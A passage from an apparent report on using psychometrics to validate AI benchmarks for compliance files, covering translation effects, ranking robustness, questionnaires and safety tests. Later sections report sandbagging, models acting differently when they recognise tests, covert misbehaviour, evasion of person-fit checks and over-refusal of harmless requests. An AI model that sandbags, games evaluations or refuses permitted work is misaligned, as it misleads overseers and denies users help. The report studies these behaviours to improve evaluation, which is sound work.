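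The percentages leave out the anchors, which are the most stable questions by design. If no anchor has DIF, the share of MGSM questions with DIF falls from 48% of those tested to 36% of all 250. The significance tests treat the models as independent, although models on the same leaderboard are often closely related, so some of the flags may be false positives. However, chance cannot explain the size of the shifts. With 100 independent models, chance would produce an average apparent shift of only about 0.2 logits on questions of medium difficulty.

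Translation also changed how well questions separated strong models from weak ones, a property called discrimination. The correlation between a question's discrimination in one language and in another averaged only about 0.10. When the researchers split the models into two halves and compared them in the same language, the correlation was about 0.6, so noise is not the main reason for the low correlation between languages.

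The evidence does not fully support their advice to treat science and technology questions as more stable across languages. They based it on the order of difficulty, which changed least in those subjects. But 45.1% of the questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics had DIF, the highest share of any subject area, compared with 23.5% in the humanities. These results can both be true if the science questions differ widely in difficulty, because a question can then become much harder without changing its rank. A provider should check its science questions as carefully as the rest.

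### What the anchors assume

Choosing anchors by the stability of their ranks has three weaknesses. First, the analysis cannot detect a shift that all the items share, which was also a problem for the interview ratings. If translation made *every* question one logit harder in Swahili, the analysis would show no DIF, and the models would appear less able in Swahili.

A question can also keep its difficulty rank when its difficulty changes. If four questions have difficulties of −4, −1, 0 and 1 logits in English and the first rises to −2 in translation, it becomes two logits harder but is still the easiest. Using it as an anchor would distort the scale for all the others.

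The third weakness is that the method uses the same answers to choose the anchors and to test the remaining questions. A provider could avoid this by asking bilingual experts to choose anchors before anyone sees the results. On a mathematics test, they might choose bare calculations such as "15% of 240", which need almost no translation. This would also help with the first weakness, because if the models do equally well on bare calculations in both languages but worse on every word problem in one of them, the wording is the likely cause.

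### A translated test set as evidence for Article 10(4)

Suppose the company that hires telephone support staff wants to sell its system in Spain, so its data have to suit a new setting of use. It has 400 English interview transcripts with trustworthy ratings. It gets them translated into Spanish and counts how often the system's rating agrees with the trusted one, with each transcript now serving as an item.

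Translation can change how hard a transcript is to rate. Someone translating into Spanish may tidy up the hesitations and half-finished sentences that made the candidate hard to judge in the original, or may turn a clear instruction into a clumsy one.

Suppose the system rates interviews equally well in both languages and has a 73% chance of rating each English transcript correctly. If translation makes half the transcripts harder by 1.14 logits, the average shift on MGSM, the system's chance of rating those correctly falls to 47%, and its overall score on the translated transcripts falls to 60%. The company might then retrain the system even though translation caused the drop.

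Shifts in both directions are harder to notice. If a quarter of the transcripts become 1.14 logits harder in Spanish and another quarter become 1.14 logits easier, the overall score is 71%, almost the same as in English. The company might conclude that the test set works equally well in both languages. But if most of the transcripts that became easier come from one type of interview, the Spanish score would hide the system's weakness on that type.

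The company could run a DIF analysis on the transcripts, but it would need many other systems to rate them too, because one system's answers aren't enough to separate an item's difficulty from the system's ability. Bilingual reviewers can then compare the two versions of each flagged transcript and correct the translation. Dhar and colleagues recommend either correcting flagged items this way or removing them. Correction is usually better, because removal can leave the test less balanced, as it might have done with the Mini-Mental State Examination.

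Even a perfect translation contains only what English-speaking candidates said to English-speaking interviewers. Spanish candidates may describe their experience differently, or use a level of formality that English does not have. Both benchmarks in the study were originally written in English, so the results do not show how questions written in other languages would behave. To meet Article 10(4), the company should also collect some interviews conducted in Spanish and have qualified people rate them.

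### Near-ties between model families

Leaderboards often rank models whose scores differ by less than one percentage point. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) examined whether such rankings depend on which questions a benchmark contains. They compared five model families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) on five benchmarks.

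They split the models into two halves by owner, so that no owner's models helped choose the questions that would later rank them. In one half, they estimated how much easier or harder each question was for each family than the models' other answers would predict. They kept the 50% of questions on which the families differed least, choosing within each subject and difficulty level, and weighted them to preserve the benchmark's original mix. They then scored one model per owner and family in the other half, and repeated this with the halves swapped.

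Any test with half the questions will reorder some closely scored models by chance. As a control, Zheng and Yang drew 1,000 random sets of questions with the same length and mix. The table covers pairs of models from different families whose scores on the full test were within one percentage point. A pair reverses if the model with the higher full-test score gets the lower score on the selected questions.

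| Benchmark | Pairs reversed by low-DIF questions | Pairs reversed by random questions (median) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard, mostly reasoning tasks | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 points |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 points |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 points |
| WinoGrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 points |

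On MMLU-Pro, the reversal rate is close to the 50% expected if the new order were unrelated to the old one. The overall rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.95, and only 2.5–4.2% of *all* pairs from different families reversed. The benchmarks can therefore be used to distinguish strong models from weak ones, but on four of the five, a lead of less than a point is weak evidence of which model is better.

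Differences between families explain only part of the effect. On the same four benchmarks, near-tied models from the *same* family also reversed order about 10 points more often with the low-DIF questions than with random ones, so the low-DIF questions must differ from the rest in some more general way. This excess was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger for pairs from different families.

The pattern remained when the random questions also matched the low-DIF questions in how well they separated the models, and when the researchers left out each model family in turn. A different method of adjusting for ability reduced the excess to between 7.5 and 23.1 points, so the effect's existence is better established than its size. MMLU and MMLU-Pro share content, so their results do not confirm the effect independently.

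Nobody knows what the flagged questions have in common. Two AI annotators compared 250 of them with similar unflagged questions on 13 content features and found no consistent difference. No model family gained from the low-DIF questions on every benchmark. Zheng and Yang do not claim that the low-DIF questions give the correct ranking, and they are right not to, because a question that favours one family may test a skill that matters.

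Buyers and regulators should treat models within a point of each other as tied unless their order stays the same when the questions change, as should developers comparing two versions of their own model. Another reason for this caution is that, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the effects of prompt wording and of differences between annotators are often larger than the differences between the models being compared.

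### Students and chatbots

A provider may also cite its system's result on an exam written for people. That result is useful evidence only if a score means roughly the same for a chatbot as for a person. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues tested this in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026), with students as the reference group and chatbots as the focal group.

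The researchers used a 22-question high school chemistry test taken by 931 students and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. The focal group consisted of six chatbots, an older and a newer version each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which were run 20 times each. Developers have since replaced all six. For each question, the researchers matched respondents by their scores on the other questions. They removed students whose scores fell outside the chatbots' range.

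Logistic regression flagged 10 questions on each test. On the chemistry test, four favoured the chatbots and six favoured the students. Since the two groups had similar overall success rates, the raw percentages reflect the differences reasonably accurately.

| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6: interpreting a diagram of particles in a solution | 91.8% | 47.9% |
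| 14: calculating a mass from a gas volume in several steps | 82.7% | 45.8% |
| 16: tracking concentration as a solution changes | 42.9% | 91.7% |
| 17: applying conservation of matter to a whole experiment | 48.4% | 97.9% |

Two chemistry experts concluded that chatbots did better on questions with clear formal rules and avoided some common misconceptions. They also concluded that students did better on questions that required interpreting images or subtle wording, or doing long calculations. These conclusions are plausible, but the experts knew which questions the analysis had flagged and which group each one favoured, and they did not review the unflagged questions.

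As a negative control, the researchers also replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen students in 50 data sets per exam and repeated the analysis, so any flagged question would be a false positive. Logistic regression flagged no questions on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it flagged questions 5, 9 and 10 in at least 8 of the 50 data sets. Answers to those three questions were almost unrelated to the rest of the test, with correlations of 0.11 or less. Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend testing only questions with a correlation of at least 0.20. That rule removes one of the ten flagged chemistry questions.

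They also conclude that the Mantel-Haenszel method is too noisy for this purpose, but their results don't support this. In the negative control, it flagged no question more than 5 times in 50. A test at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms per question on average, so a few questions with four or five are unsurprising. In the main analysis, the two methods gave opposite directions for all 20 questions that logistic regression had flagged. This complete reversal suggests a sign error. The raw percentages agree with the logistic regression, so its directions are probably correct.

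The negative control also has a weakness, because randomly chosen students are independent of one another, while 20 runs of the same chatbot are not. A fairer control would choose six students and include each of them 20 times with small variations. Without one, the study is good evidence about these six chatbots but weak evidence about chatbots in general.

A more basic difficulty is that equal scores may not mean equal ability. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) warns that a test that works for people may not be valid or reliable for AI systems. For instance, reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire can substantially change a language model's answers but barely affects people's. Similarly, a student and a chatbot that both score 15 out of 22 in chemistry may have used different skills. An employer might take the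 student's score as a sign that they can also read a diagram, but the same score from a chatbot doesn't justify that conclusion. A provider that cites an exam result should report which kinds of question its system got wrong.

### Too few models and too many relatives

DIF analysis needs many independent respondents, and most benchmark studies have few. In the best case, where every model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the 95% margin of error for the difference in difficulty between two groups of *n* independent models is

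1.96 × √(8 / n) logits

| Models in each group | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 12 | ±1.60 logits |
| 100 | ±0.55 logits |
| 500 | ±0.25 logits |

With 12 models in each group, an analyst could miss DIF more than twice as large as the ETS threshold for large DIF. Including near-copies of the same model makes the true margin of error wider than the formula gives.

More complex IRT models can fail. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports an attempt to fit a two-parameter model to the results of 15 language models. The estimation did not converge, and it produced abilities ranging from −15.9 to 11.1 logits. The paper cites a usual minimum of 200 respondents for this kind of model. The simpler one-parameter model worked with the 15 language models and ranked them in the same order as their ordinary scores.

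There is limited evidence that a small sample of models is enough to estimate question difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated difficulties from 12 models, then repeated the analysis leaving out each model in turn. The new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals on every benchmark. But each repeat used 11 of the same 12 models, so this only shows that no single model dominated the result. Another 12 models might have given different difficulties, and a DIF analysis would have to divide the 12 into even smaller groups. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies item response models to safety benchmarks, where small samples carry the same risk.

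### Clustered abilities and the choice of software

Human test-takers' abilities often roughly follow a bell curve, and many IRT programs assume this, but AI models' abilities tend to cluster. In the study by Zeinfeld and colleagues, the chatbots' scores had two peaks, one for the older versions and one for the newer ones. Few chatbots scored between the peaks, so there were few to match with students who had middling scores. DIF on a question might also come from the older versions alone, and a single estimate for all chatbots would then describe neither cluster accurately.

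Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied these problems with simulated data, for which they knew the true abilities and difficulties. They based the simulations on six widely used benchmarks and compared four estimation methods under three IRT models, across 18,000 conditions. Classical methods could be too slow or demanding for large benchmarks. Methods that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable rankings and question estimates when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a normal distribution. A provider may therefore have no method that is both practical and reliable for a large benchmark.

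In the multilingual study, Dhar and colleagues fitted the same data with two methods. For the Rasch model, the two sets of difficulties had an average correlation of 0.93. For the two-parameter model, the discriminations had a correlation of only 0.13, and for the three-parameter model, even the difficulties were unrelated (−0.06). The researchers traced the problem to one method, which had pushed the discriminations towards zero or below, and used the other for the more complex models.

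No sample size is safe for every method and every mix of models. A provider can check its own case by simulating as many models as it has, with abilities clustered like the real ones. It would then add DIF of a known size to some questions and test whether its software flags those questions and no others. A compliance file that contains an IRT analysis should include this check.

### A second ability that looks like DIF

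Suppose half the questions in a benchmark are about mathematics and half are about history. Models from family A answer 80% of the mathematics questions and 60% of the history questions correctly, and for family B the figures are reversed. Every model scores 70% overall, so an analyst who matches models on total score compares the two families directly. Every mathematics question then favours family A by 20 percentage points, and every history question favours family B by the same amount. The analysis flags every question, although none is faulty.

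Mistakenly treating two abilities as one may partly explain why Paquin and Jain found so much DIF in MMLU. Using the Llama family as the reference group, they put 30% of the questions in ETS category B or C for the Yi family, 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar. They also found that models' ability in science and mathematics was not quite the same as their ability in other subjects. But the correlation between the two abilities was 0.965, so this division alone probably cannot explain so many flagged questions. Narrower skills, differences in training data and the large number of related models may all contribute.

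Zheng and Yang controlled for several abilities at once, using between 8 and 128 dimensions depending on the benchmark. They chose the number based on how well their statistical model predicted held-out answers. They acknowledge that some differences in ability may remain after this adjustment. The adjustment can also remove the DIF that an analyst is looking for, because the method learns the dimensions from the answers, and a peculiarity of one model family can become one of those dimensions.

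The number of abilities in the statistical model can therefore create DIF or hide it. The construct determines which abilities should count, as it did for the Czech medical school's question about childhood illnesses. When a benchmark covers several abilities, the provider should report a separate score for each and look for DIF within each.

### Publishing results question by question

All of these analyses require answers to individual questions, not just overall scores. If two models each score 70%, their totals do not show whether they answered the same questions correctly. Paquin and Jain, like Zheng and Yang, could do their work only because others had released such answers from thousands of models.

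*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely release each question, the exact input the model received, the test conditions, the model's response and the score in a standard format. The exact input matters because two testers can give the same model the same question with different instructions and get different results. To show that this is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

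The collection is large mainly because it has many questions. Each data set covers between 11 and 252 models. Eleven models are far too few for a DIF analysis, and 252 may still be too few once the analyst divides them into families and accounts for near-copies.

The main objection to publishing questions is that developers may train new models on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make later scores meaningless. A provider could publish the scores with a code number for each question and show the text only to auditors. Outside researchers could then detect DIF but could not examine the wording to find its cause.

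The US standards agency NIST has taken a step towards this kind of analysis. Its paper *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends analysing benchmark results with explicit statistical models, which can estimate each question's difficulty and separate the sources of variation in the scores. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST wants to correct evaluations that rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different measures of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty.

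A provider with item-level data could extend such a model to test for DIF by adding one term:

log-odds of a correct answer = θ − b − d

θ is the model's ability in the language of the test, b is the question's difficulty in English, and d is any extra difficulty the question has in another language. As before, the provider has to fix d at zero for a set of anchor questions. It can then state a claim in the same form as for its job interviews, for example that d lies between −0.4 and 0.4 logits for at least 90% of the questions in its Spanish test set.

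## Testing measures of a model's attitudes and safety behaviour

Questions about prejudice or politics have no correct answer, unlike mathematics questions. Providers may still need to measure a model's dispositions, which are tendencies such as favouring men, leaning towards one political side or refusing risky requests. Suppose the company that hires telephone support staff wants a language model to write reference letters for staff who leave, and has to show that the model is not sexist. The easiest method is to give the model a questionnaire on sexism that psychologists wrote for people. The score is useful only if it means the same for a model as for a person and predicts how sexist the letters will be.

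### Invariance between people and models

An analyst can test the first condition with the same factor model used for the company's ratings, treating people as the reference group and the AI model as the focal group. Metric invariance fails if a question's loading differs between the two groups.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a 60-item personality questionnaire. One item asks whether respondents are inventive and find clever ways to do things, which should reflect open-mindedness. Among 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60. When the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, about the same as the item's loading on neuroticism (0.24). Squaring the loadings shows that open-mindedness explains 36% of the variation in people's answers to the item and 6% of the variation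 in GPT-4's. The researchers also had to drop 18 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to each one every time.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that this item cannot measure GPT-4's personality. The conclusion is reasonable, but one weakness of the comparison is that the human loading describes differences between people, whereas the GPT-4 loading describes differences between runs of one model. Runs of one model might vary differently from people even if separate models varied just as people do. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is open to dispute.

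*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing 50 models on 45 human questionnaires. A single component explained 47.1% of the variation between models. Models that scored higher on it tended to attribute more conscious experience to themselves and to show less social desirability, the tendency to give answers that look good. Two models with different anxiety scores may therefore differ mainly in whether they describe themselves as having feelings.

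Comparing average scores, as many studies do, shows much less, because a model that ignores the content of the questions can still score like a typical person. Personality questionnaires word some items in reverse, so that agreement lowers the score. If half the items are reversed, a model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones. Its average is 3, which is within the range of human averages on such traits, about 2.9 to 3.7.

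*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) dismisses invariance tests on models as "trivial and irrelevant", partly because human groups from different cultures often fail them too. Those failures are a reason for caution when comparing cultures, and they do not make comparisons between people and models any more valid.

### Questionnaire scores and behaviour

Even without invariance, a questionnaire could be useful if its scores predicted behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they did, using 17 models and three constructs.

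| Construct | Questionnaire | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Stereotyped words in reference letters for 24 men and 24 women |
| Racism | Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Prosperity of the neighbourhoods a model recommends to Black and white users in ten US cities |
| Morality | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Advice on moral dilemmas |

Some of the usual checks went well. When the researchers reworded the questions, most models answered about as consistently as a comparison group of 150 people. Scores on the questionnaires also correlated as theory predicts. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). But reversing the order of the answer options, which has little effect on people, changed many of the models' answers. Only 19% of the answers that one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave on the sexism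 questionnaire stayed the same.

The questionnaire scores did not predict behaviour. Their correlations with the tasks were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative, meaning that the models that behaved worst tended to get the best scores. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on racism but recommend less equal neighbourhoods.

Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. In the factor model, this would lower the questionnaire's intercept by a different amount for each language model. Suppose the score is 3 + θ − g, where θ is the sexism that affects letters and g is the amount by which safety training lowers the score. A model with θ = 1 and g = 2 scores 2, while a model with θ = 0 and g = 0 scores 3, so the questionnaire ranks the more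 sexist model as less sexist.

The behavioural measures also have faults. The list of "communal" words, which supposedly reveal a stereotype of women, contains "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter about a woman therefore gets extra matches because "her" is also the possessive. The housing task is better controlled, because its prompts differ only in the user's race. With about 16 models, the study could also easily find a correlation of 0.4 or −0.4 when the true correlation is zero. The study is good evidence that a provider should not cite a low questionnaire score as proof of fair behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about which models behave worst.

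### A questionnaire made for models

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI. If human questionnaires fail because human traits do not suit models, questions about how models actually differ should work better.

Contreras (2026) tested this idea in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, writing 300 questions about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers, and giving each question to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five factors, measured by 100 of the questions. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards, with reliability of at least 0.93 on every factor and the same factors appearing in both halves of the data.

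Contreras then collected 2,500 answers from the same models to everyday requests. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300, and three AI judges rated all of them. The table shows how closely the measures' results for the models matched.

| Factor | Correlation of questionnaire with human ratings | Correlation of AI judges with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
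| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between models' questionnaire answers and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The most informative case is guardedness, a model's tendency to be cautious and refuse. The human ratings of guardedness were reliable enough for a correlation of up to about 0.76, but the observed correlation was slightly negative. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

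Verbosity was a partial exception, although its confidence interval includes zero and the questionnaire hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). With 25 models, the estimates for single factors are imprecise, so the average is more reliable.

Contreras's questions were made for models and avoid borrowed human traits, but a model's description of itself is still a poor guide to what it does. A provider that checked the questionnaire only against AI judges could miss this problem. On responsiveness, the questionnaire's correlation with the judges was 0.53, but with people it was only 0.18. The difference was just significant (p = 0.04) without correction for multiple tests, so the comparison needs repeating.

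The company should test the model's reference letters directly instead of using the questionnaire. It can have the model write two letters from the same employee record, changing only the name and pronouns, and ask people to rate the letters with those details hidden.

### Changing the prompt or the language

Models often decline to answer questionnaires. In *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025), six models gave valid answers to only 70% of 777 questions from questionnaires designed for people. Telling the models to play someone taking a psychological test raised the share to 90%. It also raised scores on some scales by an average of 3.3% of the maximum and lowered them on others by an average of 2.1%.

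These shifts look small, but the comparison includes only questions that the models answered under both prompts, so it cannot show whether the answers given only under the role-play prompt resemble the rest. If the company's product declines such questions in normal use, the role-play prompt also changes the respondent, because customers never give the model that instruction.

Xie and colleagues also gave the questionnaires in eight languages. On 43 of the 112 scales, scores in at least one language differed from the English scores by 5% to 20.2% of the maximum. On a five-point scale, 5% is a quarter of a point. The largest difference was in Arabic, on a scale that measures how much people's self-worth depends on God's love.

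This raw gap may be impact, if the model expresses different attitudes in Arabic (perhaps because of the Arabic texts in its training data), or DIF, if the machine translation changed what the questions ask. Xie and colleagues favour the first explanation, and the religious example fits it, but they had no anchor items, and two people checked only a sample of the translations. Either way, a provider should not apply an English attitude score to an Arabic product.

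### Safety benchmarks as measures of refusal

Safety benchmarks record what a model does with a request, so they don't depend on how the model describes itself. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, from August 2026, analyses eight of these benchmarks, covering 5,255 items and 192 models. Some contain harmful requests that a model should refuse. Others contain harmless requests that look dangerous, or questions likely to elicit common falsehoods.

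The researchers fitted a two-parameter IRT model to each benchmark, which gave every model one ability per benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the abilities of the 134 models with complete scores. Three factors explained 77% of the variance, compared with 47% for a single factor:

- **Refusal strictness**, which raises scores on three benchmarks of harmful requests and lowers them on OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark of harmless requests.
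- **Truthfulness**, which is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- **Contextual harm**, which links a benchmark of harmful requests to one about health.

Some of the statistical criteria favoured two factors, so the third is less certain. All of them rejected a single "safety" ability.

Two models can have the same average safety score but behave differently in ways that customers would notice. For example, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 40% of harmless ones averages 67.5%, and so does one that refuses 80% and answers 55%. A provider should report the refusal and answer rates separately, just as it should report separate mathematics and history scores for a benchmark that mixes the two subjects.

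The analysis gives each item one difficulty parameter and one discrimination parameter for all models, which assumes that the items work the same way in every model family. A DIF analysis between families would test that assumption. Without one, a difference in refusal strictness between two families may partly reflect that one family's training covered some of the requests.

### Unusual patterns of answers

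Once analysts know how difficult each item is, they can also check whether one model's pattern of answers is plausible. Suppose a model of average ability takes three easy items, each with an 88% chance of success, and three hard items, each with a 12% chance. It has about a 46% chance of passing all the easy items and failing all the hard ones, and about a three-in-a-million chance of doing the reverse, although it would score 3 out of 6 either way. Psychometricians call this check person-fit and use it to detect cheating and careless answers.

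The person-fit test can also detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs differently when evaluated, usually worse. The researchers simulated this by telling models to be as cautious as possible because they were being evaluated. In some runs the instruction applied to every request, and in others only to one category of harm or to requests with a trigger phrase. The researchers set the test to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

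Person-fit caught 90% of the runs that targeted one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout. A model that is cautious about everything looks like an ordinary model with a stricter refusal policy. Comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these runs. Using both checks caught at least 94% of each type, but created two chances of a false alarm.

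A third check compares a model's answer to each item with its earlier answer. It correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models behind online services. It also found that one service's answers to 33.6% of the questions in a truthfulness benchmark had changed in two months, compared with 2% from ordinary variation. A company that buys access to a model could use this check to see whether its test results still apply to the version it is using.

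These models were following an instruction in a prompt. A model trained to evade such checks might vary its answers more carefully. Better statistics also cannot fix the problem that the item difficulties come from tests. If most models are more cautious in tests than in use, that caution becomes the normal pattern, and person-fit statistics will not flag it as unusual.

### "Being tested" and "in use" as two groups

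A provider that cites a safety test is assuming invariance between two settings. In its simplest form, the assumption is

P(refuse | request, test) = P(refuse | request, use)

The groups here are settings, and the analyst matches on the request. This resembles the paired test with English and Polish names.

The matching fails if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Let r be the share of test requests that the model treats as tests, and u the share of real requests that it treats as tests. Let p₁ be its chance of refusing a request that it treats as a test, and p₀ its chance otherwise. If recognition does not depend on how harmful the request is,

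refusal rate in tests − refusal rate in use = (r − u)(p₁ − p₀)

Suppose a model recognises 80% of test requests and mistakes 5% of real requests for tests. It refuses 95% of the harmful requests it treats as tests and 70% of the others. Its refusal rate for harmful requests is therefore 90% in tests and about 71% in use.

The tester sees only the 90%. If the extra caution affects all the items equally, the IRT analysis estimates that the AI model is stricter, just as the factor model treated harshness shared by all four ratings as lower skill. Adding "this is a real situation" to the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the request is still part of a test and the AI model may treat it as one.

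There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo, an AI evaluation organisation. Covert misbehaviour increased when the experimenters suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being tested.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured both recognition of tests and behaviour in smaller open models. Of 37 models, 24 distinguished test conversations from real ones better than chance, though none did as well as people. Several strong performers dropped to about chance level when the researchers separated a conversation's purpose from its format, apparently because they had been recognising the layout of a benchmark.

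Nayan and colleagues tested behaviour by giving 35 models 200 harmful requests with different framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. These averages do not support the paper's claim that benchmarks overstate safety, because compliance was one percentage point lower in the "real" version than in the "graded" one. Individual models shifted much more, by up to 44 points. The study therefore shows that framing affects refusal, but not that these models behave worse in use.

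The formula suggests two ways to make tests more trustworthy. One is to make r and u more alike. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) observes that if a strange task makes a model suspect a test, the same task would do so in use. The test can then still represent use, whereas an artificial test environment creates a difference between the two. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developer compared how often its model stated that it was in a test when given safety tests and when given real users' prompts. The rates were similar except in tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. This check misses cases where the model recognises a test but does not say so.

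The other way is to take the requests from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut off each anonymised conversation with an earlier model after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They then compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release.

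Among kinds of behaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, and for which OpenAI also had a conventional test, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. The conventional test, which used prompts chosen for their difficulty, was right 54% of the time. In the simulation, signs that the model recognised a test were about as rare as in real use. But the simulation's estimates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst estimate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the tools available to the model.

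Of the available methods, this comes closest to a matched comparison between test and use. It requires conversations from an earlier product, which a new provider does not have, but Williams and colleagues found that public chat data also gave useful but weaker predictions.

### Simulated people

Some providers have too little data on the group they most need to test. If the hiring company had only 40 interviews with non-native speakers over 60, it might use a language model to simulate 1,000 more such candidates and run its DIF analysis on the resulting data.

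A conference paper from April 2026, *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, tried something similar with the CES-D, a questionnaire on symptoms of depression. Four models answered as people with different demographic characteristics. The analysis used an IRT model for questions with several ordered answers and found DIF between simulated men and women, but the pattern differed from the one in human data. This result weakens the paper's case for simulation as a new tool for detecting bias, because an analyst who relied on the simulated answers would have reached the wrong conclusions about how the questions work for men and women.

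Simulated respondents can pass routine checks and still misrepresent an important group. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares real and simulated people's answers to questions about PCs and mobile devices. The reliability of the simulated answers was about 0.94, almost the same as for real people. But among 374 real people who had not used the internet in the past month, 78% of the answers about PCs were in the lowest category, compared with 17% among 25 simulated people with the same description.

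*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) is more favourable to simulated answers, which reproduced the factor structure of the real questionnaire in all but one of its studies. They may help someone drafting a questionnaire to see which questions belong together. The paper also warns that simulated answers are unsuitable for studying individuals, and that repeated draws from one model are not independent people. Simulating 1,000 candidates instead of 100 would therefore add no information about real candidates.

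The simulation would also not show whether the company's raters treated older non-native speakers fairly, because a language model can only produce its own version of how such candidates speak and how raters respond. The company should interview more people, or state in its file that it could not test this group.

### What a politically "unbiased" model would have to show

A vendor faces all of these problems when it has to show that its model is politically unbiased, as the US procurement rule requires. Its first difficulty is defining the construct. In statistics, bias is a difference between an estimate and the truth. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that political neutrality has no clear definition, so political bias in this sense has none either. Political scientists instead measure ideology, the pattern of positions that someone takes, without assuming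 that any point on the scale is correct.

A vendor could give its model a political questionnaire and report a score near the centre, but the model may have scored there because it declined certain questions. For example, a model would look centrist if it gave balanced answers to 40 questions and declined the 60 on which its answers would lean one way. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) analyses refusals first and then the left–right position of the remaining answers, using a separate latent variable for each. This method measures how often a model declines to answer, but not what it would have answered.

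The score may also apply only to users who say nothing about themselves. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that a user's stated ideology had a large and consistent effect on models' political answers, and that it mattered more than any other biographical detail in every model tested. A model could therefore score as centrist in a test with anonymous prompts but, in practice, lean towards the side of each user who states an ideology.

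A more defensible approach is to replace "unbiased" with a behaviour that people can observe. The vendor could write 500 pairs of requests, such as the best case for a tax cut and for a tax rise, and have reviewers from both political sides confirm in advance that the evidence for each is about equally strong. The claim would then be:

> The model completes both kinds of request equally often, to within 5 percentage points. Reviewers who do not know the purpose of the test rate the answers as equally thorough, to within 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Both results hold when the user states a left-wing view, a right-wing view or no view.

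If the model completed one request but not the other in 10% of the pairs, the margin of error for the first gap would be about 2.8 points, small enough to test the tolerance. The vendor should also apply the same measures to political requests from real conversations, in case the model detects that the prepared pairs are a test.

This test is made for models and measures their behaviour, so it doesn't rely on traits defined for humans or assume that models behave as they describe themselves. It does not establish neutrality, because someone who thinks a neutral model should decline to argue for either side would reject the construct whatever the result. But the test can show that the claim is false, and the vendor can repeat it with the same pairs after every update. This would give a contractor that has to report material increases in bias a baseline for comparison.

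## Deciding whether the evidence is good enough for a compliance file

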